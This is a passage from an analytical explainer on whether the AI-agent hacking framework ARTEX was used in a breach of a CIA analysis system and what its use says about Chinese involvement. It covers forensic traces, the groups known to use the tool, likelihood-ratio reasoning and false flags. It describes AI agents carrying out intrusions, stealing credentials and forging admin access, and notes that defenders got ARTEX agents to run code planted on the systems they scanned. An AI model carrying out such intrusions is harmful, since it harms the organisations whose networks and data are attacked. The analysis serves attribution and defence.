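The Hacker News explains that ARTEX runs on the attacker's server and leaves no copy on the victim's machine, so investigators can't identify it as they often identify malware, by matching a file on the victim's computer to a known sample. Operators often add separate programs to control the computers they have broken into, and those may leave files behind. But Cisco Talos notes that ARTEX does not come bundled with any such program, so finding one shows only that the intruder used that program.

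On the victim's network, investigators therefore have to rely on behaviour and leftover text. Huntress lists recurring strings containing "zz" and "leaked intent IDs", which appear to be labels from ARTEX's task list. These are much better evidence of ARTEX than speed is, since another program would have little reason to produce the same labels. The Hacker News also lists sign-in attempts exactly one second apart. Such even timing is a sign of automation, but many other programs can produce it.

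Traces on the attackers' servers can be stronger evidence. Every version of the console, including the translation and the renamed copies that The Hacker News mentions, displays the same small icon in a browser tab, so scanning companies can recognise it. If a victim's logs contain the address of a server that was running an ARTEX console at the time, investigators can link the attack directly to the tool.

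They need to match the dates as well as the address, since half the consoles in Intezer's data stayed reachable for eight days or less. They may also never see the right address. ReversingLabs, a company that studies software for hidden threats, found that agents replaced blocked addresses within minutes, which implies the attacks pass through other computers on the way to the victim.

Even a good match can mislead, because some servers hold several attack tools. Censys found that 155 of the 1,465 ARTEX servers it identified also ran at least one other program it classes as a threat. Seventy of those 155 ran CyberStrikeAI, another AI hacking tool, according to Poireault. An attack from one of those 70 servers could have come from either program.

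The contents of an ARTEX server could show whether the tool was used in the breach, because the shared graph lists the targets and what the agents found. An entry for the analysis system would be close to proof that ARTEX had attacked it. Researchers have looked inside some attackers' installations, and Censys found 32 ARTEX servers with folders of attack tools open to anyone. The SpyCloud research mentioned in the December Times report came from a server that the hackers appeared to have rented, so it could in principle contain such evidence.

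Investigators might also get records from the company that supplies the language model. Paul, Weiss' *Anthropic Disrupts First Documented Case of Large-Scale AI-Orchestrated Cyberattack*, a law firm's summary, describes a 2025 campaign in which hackers used Anthropic's own chatbot, Claude, for 80 to 90 percent of the work, so Anthropic was well placed to report on it. An ARTEX operator can make such records harder to get by using a Chinese provider that is unlikely to help the FBI, or by sending requests through a middleman. Censys found software for routing or reselling access to AI models on 43 of the ARTEX servers.

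A victim who set traps in advance could collect evidence from the attacker's server. The Hacker News describes tests in which two security companies separately got ARTEX to run code they had planted on the systems it was scanning. The code ran in the part of the attacker's server that held the operator's passwords and keys. One company, NebuSec, succeeded in 33 of 36 runs, but it chose the traps itself, and the figure does not predict how often they would work on real attackers. Neither company showed that it could take over the rest of the server. There is no public sign that the analysis system contained such traps.

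### How an identification can go wrong

Investigators could mistake a similar program for ARTEX. Cisco Talos describes several AI tools built for the same purpose, including HexStrike AI and PentAGI, and found more than 700 reachable installations of PentAGI. CyberStrikeAI has a history much like ARTEX's. *ThreatBook Kills Open-Source Version of CyberStrikeAI After Hackers Use It* (The Hacker News, 2026) reports that the tool's owner, ThreatBook, discontinued it after attackers abused it, but that independent copies remain available. *Threat actors use AI-assisted framework to target Linux systems* (Maniath and Jasmin, 2026) describes how an AI-assisted framework sped up break-ins to Linux servers. Microsoft tagged the post "CyberStrike", so the framework was probably CyberStrikeAI or a version of it.

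Speed and automation are therefore not enough to identify ARTEX. The campaign Anthropic reported in 2025 took place before ARTEX was public, but an investigator who saw only its pace might now attribute it to ARTEX. The identification by the Times's sources is fairly strong if they meant that someone had found ARTEX's own labels in the logs, but weak if they meant that the attack looked like the work of AI agents.

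The method of entry may not help much with attribution either. ARTEX typically launches many attacks on known flaws that the target has not yet fixed, according to Constantin. Anyone can exploit a known flaw, with or without AI, and several groups may be trying the same one in the same week. An investigator could find traces of ARTEX on a network and wrongly blame it for a theft by a different intruder who had used the same flaw.

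YAC News reports that ReversingLabs examined 184 versions of ARTEX and sorted them into 11 families, some of them under new names or behind innocent-looking page titles. An operator can make ARTEX hard to recognise by removing its telltale strings. Someone using another tool could also copy those strings, which Huntress has described, to make an attack look like ARTEX. That would take some effort, and a hacker who only wanted to hide behind ARTEX could use ARTEX itself.

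According to a Cloud Security Alliance note cited by YAC News, an altered, ready-made package of ARTEX contained a backdoor, a hidden entrance that gave outsiders control of the computer running it. Users had downloaded the package about 9,000 times, and 62 installations on the internet were running it in early November. An attack from one of those servers might therefore be the work of someone other than the person who set it up. Investigators could check this possibility, but it is not a likely explanation of the CIA breach, since the alliance found no public report that anyone had used the backdoor.

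Investigators may also have been quicker to see ARTEX in ambiguous logs if they had just read a warning about it. By late November the FBI had issued its alert and the tool was in the news. *What is ARTEX?* (Stanton, 2026) notes that the alert coincided with a series of outages affecting Microsoft 365, US air traffic and several banks, and that no evidence had emerged linking any of them to ARTEX. Investigators would also have learned from the alert which traces to look for, which could have made a correct identification easier.

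### The missing indicators

The accounts of the December Times report include no indicators of compromise from the analysis system, a gap ThreatRoundup had already noted in November. Readers still have to rely on the Times's sources for the identification.

The investigators' identification of ARTEX is probably right. Investigators with access to the network have logs that outsiders lack, and they could compare those logs with published descriptions of ARTEX. The claim was also firmer in the second Times article than in the first. But it is hard to be much more confident without knowing whether the identification is based on ARTEX's own labels, a server address or just the speed of the attack.

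The agencies could settle much of this without revealing what the intruders took. If they shared a few server addresses with dates, Censys or Intezer could check their own scans for an ARTEX console at those addresses on those dates.

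## Who has used ARTEX

Proof that someone used ARTEX against the analysis system would narrow the list of suspects only if the tool had few or unusual users. By late November, its known users included someone who stole personal data from South Korean financial institutions, several groups that researchers link to the Chinese state, and two North Korean state-backed groups.

The FBI refers to "a variety of malicious cyber actors" without listing them. The public cases probably underrepresent careful operators and those with obscure victims, because researchers tend to find operators who leave a server open to the internet or attack a customer of a large security company.

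### Attacks on South Korean and Japanese finance

The first real break-ins that researchers tied to ARTEX were in South Korea. CrowdStrike's *Unknown Threat Actor Uses AI-Driven ARTEX to Target South Korean Finance* (2026), published on 7 October, describes a targeted campaign in which an intruder took data from financial institutions. The FBI says the intruder took the personal information of about 67,000 people and calls the attacks financially motivated. CrowdStrike did not identify the intruder.

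Much of what the public knows about the operator comes from folders that the operator carelessly left open. The folders held records of sessions with Claude Code, Anthropic's programming assistant. Bot Mutiny's *CrowdStrike Says China-Linked Group Used ARTEX AI Agents and DeepSeek* (2026) links to a summary of reporting on them by BleepingComputer, a security news site.

Seongsu Park of the security company Zscaler examined the operator's workspace. According to IntelFusions' *China-aligned hackers used AI agents in ConnectWise breach* (2026), the workspace's prompt histories run from 4 August to 4 October and show the operator using ARTEX alongside Claude Code, OpenAI's Codex and Grok. DeepSeek made a first pass at each target, and the operator then told GLM to look for gaps in DeepSeek's work. The histories begin nine days after ARTEX's release, though the operator may have started using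 ARTEX later.

These files are good evidence that the operator used ARTEX, but weaker evidence that ARTEX carried out any particular theft, because several other AI tools were running in the same workspace.

The files also suggest that the operator speaks Chinese. That does not establish that the operator lives in China, and even an operator who does may have no connection to its government. Chinese Foreign Ministry spokesperson Mao Ning denied any knowledge of the incidents, according to Greig (2026, *Microsoft blames ConnectWise attacks on Chinese state hacker using ARTEX AI agents*). IntelFusions says Microsoft does not link this operator to Storm-0940, the group it blames for the ConnectWise attack.

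The Japanese cases are much less well documented. Greig reports that ARTEX was implicated in attacks on Japanese financial institutions as well as South Korean ones, and wrote in November that the attacks had caused national scandals in both countries. He does not name the Japanese victims, date the attacks or say how many people's data they exposed. The South Korean operator could be responsible, since that workspace mentioned targets in 19 countries and territories, but someone else may have carried out the attacks.

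Microsoft's *ARTEX abuse expands as cybercriminals target financial sector* (2026) describes a financially motivated group, Storm-3358, that began using ARTEX against financial organisations in October. Storm-3358 may be a second thief, since the South Korean operator had been active since August. The two could also be the same, if Microsoft was late to notice the existing operator.

Storm-3358's nationality is also uncertain. *Microsoft Says Chinese and North Korean State Hackers Are Now Running AI* (Faisal, 2026) lists it among the "Chinese-nexus" groups, but Microsoft's summary of its findings mentions only the group's financial motive. A reader of Faisal's list could easily mistake a criminal group for another arm of the Chinese state.

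### The ConnectWise compromise

ConnectWise makes software for managing other organisations' computers. Its Cloud Backup service copies customers' data from Microsoft 365 and Google Workspace. To do this, it has standing permission to enter each customer's tenant, the customer's own area of Microsoft's cloud. In October hackers obtained the service's credentials and used that permission, which did not require any employee to sign in. Security researchers call this a supply chain attack because the intruder reaches many victims through one supplier.

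Microsoft's *AI-driven, large-scale nation-state campaign using ARTEX enables supply chain compromise* (2026), published on 21 October, attributes the campaign to Storm-0940. The group had first tried the cruder method of trying passwords on 327 accounts at eight organisations. It failed more than 151,000 times in the days up to 14 October, according to Kapko's *Microsoft pins ConnectWise supply-chain attack to China-state aligned threat group* (2026). Greig adds that nearly 98 percent of the activity consisted of lockouts, in which the system stops accepting attempts on an account. IntelFusions reports that none of the attempts succeeded.

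Microsoft connected the two attacks through an internet address. Addresses published on 15 October, when reports of the ConnectWise compromise appeared, were in the same range as the server behind the password attempts. The next day, ConnectWise shared an address that matched that server exactly. Two unrelated groups are unlikely to have used the same address within a few days of each other, although hosting companies rent the same address to different customers over time.

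The match is good evidence that one group carried out both attacks, but it does not show who the group is. To name the group, Microsoft relied on its own tracking of Storm-0940, which it says has been active since 2021 and usually steals data. The ConnectWise intruders also used one of the group's regular methods, adding their own credentials to applications that already had access to a customer's data, but other hackers could copy that method.

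Storm-0940 has no known aliases at other security companies, so outsiders have little to compare Microsoft's tracking with. Burke (2026), in *China State-Aligned Group Storm-0940 Used Agentic AI*, quotes Microsoft as saying it "assesses" that the group was responsible. This is a judgement, and the quoted passage includes no probability or confidence level.

Microsoft calls Storm-0940 "China state-aligned", which is almost as vague as "China-linked". The title of Microsoft's report and Greig's headline use firmer terms, "nation-state campaign" and "Chinese state hacker" respectively.

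The damage is hard to measure. Microsoft says ARTEX helped the group "reach" more than 2,250 tenants, with 2,900 sign-in attempts a minute. But Kapko points out that Microsoft did not say how many customers the group had compromised, and Microsoft warned that a successful sign-in does not necessarily mean that anyone took data.

The rate is also puzzling because Kapko gives the same figure, 2,900 a minute, as the peak of the failed password attempts in the days before. Microsoft may have combined the reach of one operation with the speed of the other.

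Some customers suffered intrusions. In several tenants, the agents then explored the system and changed credentials, identities and privileged roles, which can let an intruder return after the original vulnerability is fixed. ConnectWise shut down several services on 17 October and began restoring them four days later.

Storm-0940 had also targeted hundreds of other organisations since September, including government bodies, defence companies and think tanks. Greig quotes Microsoft as saying that most of this targeting failed but that the group gained lasting privileged access at "many organizations".

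### Vapor Panda

The state-aligned campaign with the most detailed public evidence is the one CrowdStrike described on 29 October. *VAPOR PANDA Uses AI-Driven ARTEX to Grow Global Espionage Campaign* (2026) attributes it to a group that CrowdStrike had tracked since 2021. Starting on 17 October, the group used ARTEX against more than 200 organisations. Over 11 days, activity from a single controller (the server from which an operator directs the agents) reached at least 14 countries.

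The group's targets included foreign ministries in Latin America, Europe, Asia and the Middle East, according to The Hacker News' *Chinese Hackers Use AI-Powered ARTEX to Target Over 200 Organizations Worldwide* (2026). It also targeted the offices of a European country's president and prime minister, telecommunications companies, and 19 US organisations in fields such as semiconductors, defence and nuclear power.

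CrowdStrike confirmed that the intruders broke into nine organisations and continued working inside them. At least 12 more faced password attacks or scans for credentials. About 180 other targets have no publicly described activity beyond the targeting itself. Among the confirmed damage, Bot Mutiny lists extensive intrusions at the foreign ministries of two Latin American countries and the compromise of an interior ministry in the Middle East.

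The group almost certainly used ARTEX. The controller intermittently exposed the attackers' tools, target files and transcripts of the agents' work, and CrowdStrike recovered some of the transcripts. In them, a person tells the agents, for example, to extract administrators' passwords.

The evidence for a Chinese operator comes partly from the same transcripts. The operator's instructions were in Chinese, were labeled "human instruction" and had timestamps in China Standard Time. The time zone is a setting, and a program written in China might use it by default. The instructions are better evidence because somebody had to write them. A hacker from another country could have written in Chinese to mislead investigators, but would have had to do so even in working notes not meant for the public, or else have exposed the server deliberately.

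Even so, an attacker's language and working hours are weak evidence of who employs them. Zorz (2026), in *AI agents scale and speed up Chinese-linked attacks*, describes a separate campaign that used CyberStrikeAI against schools and universities in Africa and Latin America. The security company Kaspersky found Chinese comments in the attackers' scripts and noticed that the attackers mostly restarted their servers during business hours. It concluded that the operator probably spoke Chinese, but did not link the campaign to any known group.

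CrowdStrike had more evidence. The intruders installed a backdoor called BloodAlchemy on the networks of the nine confirmed victims. The Hacker News describes it as a derivative of an older backdoor, ShadowPad. The intruders also targeted foreign ministries, which suggests they wanted diplomatic secrets, and few criminals would know how to sell those.

The activity only partly matches Vapor Panda's past behaviour. CrowdStrike had never seen the group use AI tools, so it could not have recognised the group by its use of ARTEX. Vapor Panda had mainly targeted governments, think tanks, and energy and mining organisations, but its range of targets had now grown. CrowdStrike says this is because ARTEX lets a small team pursue more targets than it could by hand. This is plausible, but it also means the new targets are not much help in identifying the group.

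An attack on a Greek government body shows how much the operator contributed. The operator gave an agent a directory taken from the organisation's mail server in 2022, containing authentication keys that nobody appeared to have changed since. The agent used the keys to forge an administrator's pass and read people's mail. It found settings for the organisation's private network in one user's sent messages and combined them with a key that the operator said came from an email leak in May 2024.

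ARTEX could not have supplied the old directory or the leaked key. Investigators may learn more about the operator by asking who already had such material than by studying the tool. Sometimes many people had it, though, because stolen files change hands.

The attribution rests on CrowdStrike's work alone. Bot Mutiny noted in early November that neither CrowdStrike's report nor BleepingComputer's article cited confirmation from a government or a victim. CrowdStrike also has a commercial interest, since it reported that the operators told their agents to look for Windows machines without Falcon, the security product it sells, which makes Falcon look effective. But wanting to advertise Falcon would not give the company much reason to blame China in particular.

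### Salt Typhoon and the North Korean groups

On 25 November, the day after the Times first reported the CIA breach, Microsoft published a longer report on ARTEX and named six groups that had misused it: Storm-0940, Storm-3358, Crystal Typhoon, Salt Typhoon, Onyx Sleet and Pearl Sleet. In Microsoft's naming system, "Typhoon" indicates China and "Sleet" indicates North Korea, while "Storm" is a provisional label for groups Microsoft is still identifying.

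The report names North Korean groups. Bureau of AI's *Microsoft said Chinese and North Korean state hackers, including Salt Typhoon* (2026) identifies Onyx Sleet and Pearl Sleet as state-sponsored, and Faisal also ties both to North Korea. Headlines about the report tended to lead with China or Salt Typhoon, the best-known group on its list.

US agencies believe Salt Typhoon broke into at least nine telecommunications companies in 2024, according to Greig (2026), in *Microsoft*. The attack allegedly gave the hackers access to communications from the phones of Donald Trump and JD Vance. A group with that record did not need ARTEX to break into difficult targets, so it probably uses the tool to save time.

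There is much less public evidence that Salt Typhoon has used ARTEX than that Vapor Panda has. Greig reports that Salt Typhoon and Crystal Typhoon have added the program to their tools, but he mentions no victim, date or server. Microsoft is well placed to know, because it runs cloud services that many victims use and can see attacks across them. Readers still have to trust that it has correctly identified both the tool and the group.

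The identification of the tool may be less certain than it sounds. Greig quotes Microsoft as saying that the most reliable sign of ARTEX is that it makes a wide variety of requests in a short time, with repeated variations on the same technique. ARTEX sometimes also transmits distinctive features of the tools built into it. The features that IntelFusions lists for the ConnectWise attack are mostly ordinary, such as the names that common Python libraries and the download program curl give when they contact a server. Many harmless programs give the same names. Microsoft may have had better evidence, but these traces alone could not distinguish ARTEX from its rivals.

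The seven names could stand for fewer than seven groups, because each security company tracks hackers from the attacks it happens to see and chooses its own labels. For example, CrowdStrike's Vapor Panda overlaps with a group that Trend Micro calls Earth Estries. CrowdStrike treats Vapor Panda's campaign as separate from Storm-0940's, but Vapor Panda could still overlap with one of the other groups on Microsoft's list.

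No Russian or Iranian group appears on the list. This is weak evidence that none uses ARTEX, because Microsoft can name only the groups it has recognised. In October, Microsoft had already said that hackers "from various regions" were using the program.

### Attacks with no known operator

In some cases, researchers have found ARTEX without identifying who was behind it. The Dutch Institute for Vulnerability Disclosure (DIVD), which reports security flaws to the organisations they affect, said its own network was attacked with ARTEX in September. Bot Mutiny, again summarising BleepingComputer, reports that the attack went from first entry to full control in 12 minutes, with more than 450,000 requests and 2,500 scripts.

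DIVD attributed the attack to an AI agent acting autonomously, but somebody must still have started the program, and that person's motive and nationality are unknown. The attack also involved two zero-days, flaws that the software's makers did not yet know about, whereas ARTEX is usually described as a program that tries well-known flaws very quickly.

Bureau of AI lists financial institutions in India, the UK domain registrar 123 Reg and the European Commission as further targets of campaigns linked to ARTEX. Its summary does not date these attacks or identify the attackers. Without more detail, the European Commission case cannot count as another state operation, although the Commission would be an obvious target for a foreign intelligence service.

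The exposed consoles, many of them run by researchers and authorised testers, are also weak evidence of their users' nationality. The Hacker News reports that 80 percent of the consoles with a readable title had a Chinese interface, 19 percent an English one and about 1 percent a Korean one. The interface language depends on which version of the program someone installed, so a researcher in London who installed the original would also have a Chinese console.

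### How many attacks there have been

The researchers' published figures on ARTEX are mostly counts of things other than attacks, although press reports of "dozens" or "scores" of attacks suggest that someone has counted them. When Greig summarised Zscaler's study of the South Korean operator, "dozens" referred to industries. In November, Greig described the FBI alert as a warning about breaches in "dozens of critical sectors", but the FBI names ten.

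Other figures are counts of targets. CrowdStrike's 200 organisations and Microsoft's "hundreds" include many that the hackers never got into. The hackers tried to sign in to the 2,250 ConnectWise tenants, and Zscaler's 19 countries and territories are where the targets mentioned in the operator's workspace are located. Adding these figures together would count some organisations twice and treat failed attempts as break-ins.

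CrowdStrike's count of nine confirmed break-ins is the clearest, but it covers only 11 days of one group's work. Microsoft's "many organizations", the South Korean institutions and DIVD would add to it. The true total is probably at least in the dozens, but that is an inference. Kapko quotes Igor Tsyganskiy, an executive vice president at Microsoft, calling the ConnectWise attack "one of many" in a wave of AI-driven attacks since early October. Tsyganskiy did not say how many attacks there were or how many involved ARTEX.

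The table lists the evidence that the attackers used ARTEX separately from the evidence about who they were, because one can be strong when the other is weak.

| Campaign or group | Motive | Suspected country | Evidence for ARTEX | Evidence for the culprit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| South Korean financial institutions, August to October | money | none established; operator speaks Chinese | strong: operator's own files | fair for the language; no public name in the research |
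| Japanese financial institutions, dates unclear | unclear | none established | thin: brief press accounts | none public |
| Storm-3358, financial sector, from October | money | disputed | fair: one company's finding | thin |
| DIVD, September | unknown | none established | fair: the victim's own statement | none public |
| Storm-0940, including ConnectWise, September and October | data theft | China | fair: one company's finding | fair: matching address and methods, but no outside check |
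| Vapor Panda, from 17 October | espionage | China | strong: recovered transcripts | fairly strong: language, backdoor and targets |
| Salt Typhoon and Crystal Typhoon, by November | probably espionage | China | fair: one company's finding, no public case | thin: no public case to examine |
| Onyx Sleet and Pearl Sleet, by November | unclear | North Korea | fair: one company's finding, no public case | thin: no public case to examine |

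## How far the use of ARTEX points to China

The use of ARTEX makes it somewhat more likely that the hackers were China-linked, but it is too weak as evidence to support the accusation alone. Two people familiar with the matter told the New York Times in November that it was one of "some initial signs" of Chinese involvement. The New York Post later described it as a major sign, according to Inquisitr, but the earlier, more modest description fits better.

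The use of ARTEX points to China only if it fits China better than it fits the other suspects. It fits China well, but it also fits North Korean groups and ordinary thieves, both of whom had used ARTEX by the time the CIA breach became public.

### The case for suspecting China

ARTEX came from a Chinese engineer and had a Chinese interface. The English translation appeared on 8 October, more than ten weeks after the release. Until then, people who read Chinese could find and use the program most easily. This gave Chinese hackers an early advantage, but the language was not much of a barrier to others because a browser can translate a web console.

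Chinese espionage groups also took the tool seriously. Trent (2026) notes in *ARTEX at Scale* that in one intrusion, Vapor Panda's agents used about 1.4 billion input tokens (the fragments of text a model reads) on planning alone, far more than a casual trial would need. The group's choice of targets also helps the case. Vapor Panda used ARTEX against foreign ministries, although a careful spy service might be expected to keep a noisy tool away from sensitive government networks.

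The choice of victim fits China but is only weak evidence of Chinese involvement. It makes a criminal attacker less likely, unless the AI agents came across the network during a broad sweep, but Russian or Iranian intelligence would want the CIA's information just as much.

Dakota Cary, who studies Chinese hacking at the Atlantic Council think tank, gave the Times a more general reason to suspect China. According to IANS, Cary said China's security services have a long list of targets, including well-defended government agencies. Constantin quotes Cary as saying that when a better tool appears, those services are "often some of the first hackers to deploy it".

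There is good evidence that China-linked groups use AI in cyberattacks. In November 2025, Anthropic disclosed the first reported case of AI running most of a large hacking campaign. The attackers used Claude, and Anthropic blamed a Chinese state-sponsored group. Paul, Weiss put the number of targets at about 30, including government agencies. According to Trend Micro's *2026 H1 APT Report*, the company's researchers first documented China-aligned groups building generative AI into several stages of their attacks in the first half of 2026.

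North Korean hackers were also early users of ARTEX, which makes early use harder to treat as a sign of China. On 29 October, the day CrowdStrike described Vapor Panda's campaign, Microsoft published *Tracking AI adoption in North Korean threat actor tradecraft* (2026). IntelFusions' summary of it, *North Korea's hackers have woven AI into daily operations* (2026), says that two North Korean groups, Onyx Sleet and Pearl Sleet, had started using ARTEX. Microsoft also ranked the most active North Korean groups on a four-stage scale of AI adoption. It put three in the top stage, where groups use AI throughout their work, and none in the bottom stage, where hackers are still experimenting.

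China's state-aligned groups were also not clearly the first to attack with ARTEX. The South Korean bank hacker's files begin in August. Vapor Panda's campaign started ten days after CrowdStrike published its report on the bank attacks, and by then any hacker who read security news could have known about the tool.

Cary's observation therefore makes it easy to believe that a Chinese service would have used ARTEX within months of its release, but it gives much less reason to rule out others doing the same.

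### The developer and the language models

ARTEX was free to download from the first day, so the developer's nationality is weak evidence of who used it. It would be good evidence if the developer had kept the program private or shared it with only a few acquaintances. Hackers working for Russia, China and criminal gangs have all used Cobalt Strike, a penetration testing program that an American developed, and investigators do not treat its use as a sign of American involvement.

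Greig reports that at least one Chinese company now sells access to a version of ARTEX. If investigators could show that the intruders used that service and not a free copy, its customer list might help identify them, and many of the customers might well be Chinese. Nobody has said publicly which version the intruders used on the analysis system.

The language model behind the agents is also weak evidence of the attackers' origin, because hackers mix models from different countries. According to CrowdStrike's analysis, quoted in Bot Mutiny's *ARTEX AI and Claude Code Linked to South Korea Bank Hacks* (2026), the South Korean bank hacker combined Chinese and American models and probably reached DeepSeek through a reseller.

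An AI model's country of origin can mislead investigators about who used it. The Chinese state-sponsored group that Anthropic caught in 2025 was using an American model, so an investigator who went by the model alone would have suspected an American. In early 2026, a hacker whom Amazon described as Russian-speaking and financially motivated broke into hundreds of FortiGate firewalls, devices that guard the edge of a network, with attack plans drawn up by Claude and DeepSeek, a Chinese model. The same investigator might have suspected a Chinese hacker in that case. Arete's *Threat Actor Leverages AI to Breach FortiGate Devices* treats the campaign as evidence that AI makes attackers more efficient without replacing their skill.

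In the South Korean investigation, personal details led CrowdStrike to a possible suspect. The company found them while analysing the attacker's AI coding sessions and infrastructure, and they pointed to a 26-year-old in Guangdong province, according to The Straits Times' *Suspect behind South Korea bank hacks may be 26-year-old in China* (2026). *CrowdStrike links South Korean bank breaches to AI tools* (Stanciuc, 2026) reported that even with these details, the company could not confirm the link.

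If that suspicion is correct, a guess of "China" based on ARTEX would have been right about the country but could still have been wrong about the government, since no public evidence ties the suspect to the Chinese state. The motive would not have settled the matter either, because the records showed no specific plan to make money, according to Bot Mutiny's summary of BleepingComputer's reporting. Such a hacker is "China-linked" in a loose sense, but is not what most readers of the Times would have pictured.

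### How much the clue changes the odds

Analysts can use a likelihood ratio to measure how strongly the use of ARTEX points to China. The ratio is the probability that the hackers would use ARTEX if they were China-linked, divided by the probability that they would use it if they were not.

To use the ratio, one first turns a probability into odds. A 50 percent chance is odds of 1 to 1, and a 75 percent chance is odds of 3 to 1. The rule for updating, known as Bayes' rule, is then a multiplication:

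odds after the clue = odds before the clue × likelihood ratio

Liu Chang, a spokesman for the Chinese embassy in Washington, told the Times that Beijing opposes the use of cybersecurity issues "to smear China", according to IANS. The embassy would probably have said much the same whether or not Chinese hackers were responsible, so the statement has a likelihood ratio close to 1 and should barely change the odds.

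The inputs in this example are illustrative, and nobody has measured them. Suppose that, before hearing about the tool, an analyst sees a 50 percent chance that the hackers were China-linked, and that China-linked hackers would use ARTEX in 30 percent of comparable intrusions and other hackers in 15 percent. The likelihood ratio is 0.30 ÷ 0.15 = 2. The odds that the hackers were China-linked therefore rise from 1:1 to 2:1, a probability of about 67 percent.

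If China-linked hackers use a tool twice as often as everyone else, finding it in a breach raises the chance that they were responsible from even to two in three. That is "likely" on the US intelligence scale, with a one-in-three chance that somebody else did it.

The 15 percent figure combines suspects who may differ in how often they use ARTEX. Suppose it is the average for two equally likely groups: Russian and Iranian services, who would use ARTEX in 5 percent of comparable intrusions, and criminals and North Korean hackers, who would use it in 25 percent. The use of ARTEX then lowers the chance that Russia or Iran was responsible from 25 percent to about 6 percent, and raises the chance that criminals or North Koreans were responsible from 25 percent to 28 percent. On these figures, the use of ARTEX is stronger evidence against Russian or Iranian responsibility than for Chinese responsibility,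 at least if the absence of Russian and Iranian groups from Microsoft's list of known users reflects their actual behavior.

If investigators had already ruled out Russia and Iran on other grounds, the comparison would be 30 percent against 25 percent. The ratio would be only 1.2, which would raise a probability of 50 percent to 55 percent.

The ratio would be much higher if other hackers rarely used the tool. If they used it in 6 percent of comparable intrusions, the ratio would be 5 and the probability, starting from even odds, would be 83 percent. A probability of 90 percent would require a ratio of 9, which means other hackers would use ARTEX in only about 3 percent of such intrusions. That rate is hard to believe for a free program with thousands of copies in circulation.

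The starting probability matters as much as the ratio. Given the same evidence about the tool, an analyst who already suspected China because of its long record of spying on US agencies would end up much surer that China was responsible than one who did not.

| Illustrative chance of China before the clue | Ratio of 1.2 | Ratio of 2 | Ratio of 5 | Ratio of 9 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 30% | 34% | 46% | 68% | 79% |
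| 50% | 55% | 67% | 83% | 90% |
| 70% | 74% | 82% | 92% | 95% |

An official could be "quite confident" about China and mention ARTEX as a reason, even if ARTEX had added little to that confidence. For example, if the use of ARTEX were twice as likely with China behind the breach as with someone else behind it, an analyst who was already 70 percent confident that China was responsible would become about 82 percent confident.

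All of this assumes that the intruders used ARTEX. If the analyst is only 80 percent sure of that, the result in the main example falls from 67 percent to about 62 percent. The drop is small because the use of ARTEX was never very strong evidence of Chinese involvement. The same doubt would lower the result more in an argument that relied more heavily on the tool.

The apparent use of ARTEX against the FBI and the Agriculture Department may add little to the evidence pointing to China. If one group carried out all three attacks, it may have chosen the tool once and kept using it, in which case three uses are little better evidence of the group's nationality than one. Multiplying the ratio of 2 for each attack would give a ratio of 8 and turn even odds into 89 percent, but that calculation assumes the tool was chosen independently each time.

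### Why the share of Chinese users is the wrong number

Even if a high share of ARTEX's users are Chinese, the tool's use in this breach could be worthless as a clue to China's involvement. There is some evidence that the share is high, since most of the exposed consoles have a Chinese interface and several of the groups that researchers have caught using the tool are linked to China.

Imagine 1,000 comparable intrusions, 800 by China-linked hackers and 200 by others. If both groups used ARTEX in 10 percent of their intrusions, there would be 80 China-linked intrusions with ARTEX and 20 by others. China-linked hackers would be responsible for 80 percent of the ARTEX cases, the same as their share of all the cases. The likelihood ratio would be 1, so the use of ARTEX would not be evidence of who was responsible.

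In another hypothetical case, China-linked hackers carried out only 100 of the 1,000 intrusions and used ARTEX in 30 of them, while others carried out 900 and used it in 45. China-linked hackers used the tool in 30 percent of their intrusions and the others in 5 percent, so the ratio is 6. Although China-linked hackers account for just 40 percent of the ARTEX cases, the use of ARTEX would be a strong clue, because it would raise the chance of a China-linked culprit from 10 percent to 40 percent.

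To calculate the ratio, researchers would need to know how often each set of hackers breaks in without ARTEX. Published work on the tool omits those cases because the researchers were looking for ARTEX. The intrusions would also have to resemble the one at the CIA. A thief who uses ARTEX on banks every week counts for little in the comparison if he or she would never try to break into an intelligence agency's network.

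No one has published a count of ARTEX break-ins at places like the analysis system. If a count showed that China-linked hackers had carried out 60 percent of them, that share would be a sensible estimate for this case before any other evidence. It would already include the effect of the tool, so an analyst who then multiplied the odds by the likelihood ratio would be counting ARTEX twice.

Without these figures, any estimate of the real ratio is a judgement. A ratio between 1.2 and 3 seems reasonable, and would raise a 50 percent probability to roughly 55 to 75 percent. The ratio is probably above 1, because Chinese hackers had the language advantage and a number of them adopted the tool. It is unlikely to be much higher than 3, because criminals and North Korean groups were using ARTEX too.

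This estimate depends on the date of the break-in. If it had happened in August, when the tool had few users, a ratio near the top of the range, or even above it, would be defensible. By November anyone could have started using it. Infobae's translation of the December Times article describes China-linked hackers as leading a trend towards AI-based attacks that also includes other hostile governments and criminal groups. This fits the view that the use of ARTEX points to China a little more than to anyone else.

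### Framing another country

A false flag is a trace left, or a tool chosen, to make an attack look like someone else's work. The best-known case in hacking is Olympic Destroyer, malware that disrupted the Wi-Fi and website of the Winter Olympics in Pyeongchang, South Korea, during the opening ceremony in February 2018. Researchers at different security companies saw similarities to the work of North Korean and Chinese hackers.

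The most persuasive clue pointed to North Korea. Microsoft's programming tools add a hidden list of the tools used, called a Rich header, to the Windows programs they build. The security company Kaspersky found that the header in Olympic Destroyer exactly matched one in malware from Lazarus, a North Korean group.

Kaspersky's researchers grew suspicious because the attackers' behaviour on the victims' networks did not fit Lazarus. They rechecked the header, which indicated that the malware had been built with a 1998 version of Microsoft's tools. But the program referred to a Microsoft software library that did not exist when that version came out. Somebody had copied the header from a Lazarus program to mislead investigators. In October 2020, US prosecutors charged six officers of the GRU, Russia's military intelligence agency, over a series of attacks that included this one.

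The Russian officers had to forge a record, and they made a mistake in it. Framing China with ARTEX would be easier and the deception harder to expose, because a hacker who wants to look Chinese can run the real ARTEX, with its original Chinese interface and a Chinese model behind it. The program's traces would all be genuine, so investigators would find no contradiction in them. They would need other evidence of the deception, such as the instructions the operator typed or the way the operator paid for a server.

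Greig reports that Microsoft has found ARTEX's users already vary some of their traces. They change the address an attack comes from and the name their software gives when it contacts a server, mostly to get past security systems that block known addresses and names. The same changes could help a hacker imitate another group.

A false flag would be easy, but that does not make it likely. A hacker who wants to frame China needs the victim to discover the attack, and most spies would prefer that nobody did. The possibility also has a limited effect on the estimate. If, in the main example, 5 percent of the intrusions by other hackers were attempts to frame China, and all of those used ARTEX, other hackers would use the tool in about 19 percent of comparable intrusions instead of 15 percent. The ratio would fall from 2 to about 1.6, and the probability of a China-linked culprit from 67 percent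 to 61 percent.

Publicity may make the problem worse in later cases. Times readers have known since 24 November that investigators treat ARTEX as a sign of Chinese involvement. A hacker planning a break-in after that date has more reason to use it as a disguise than the people who broke into the analysis system had.

### When tools spread

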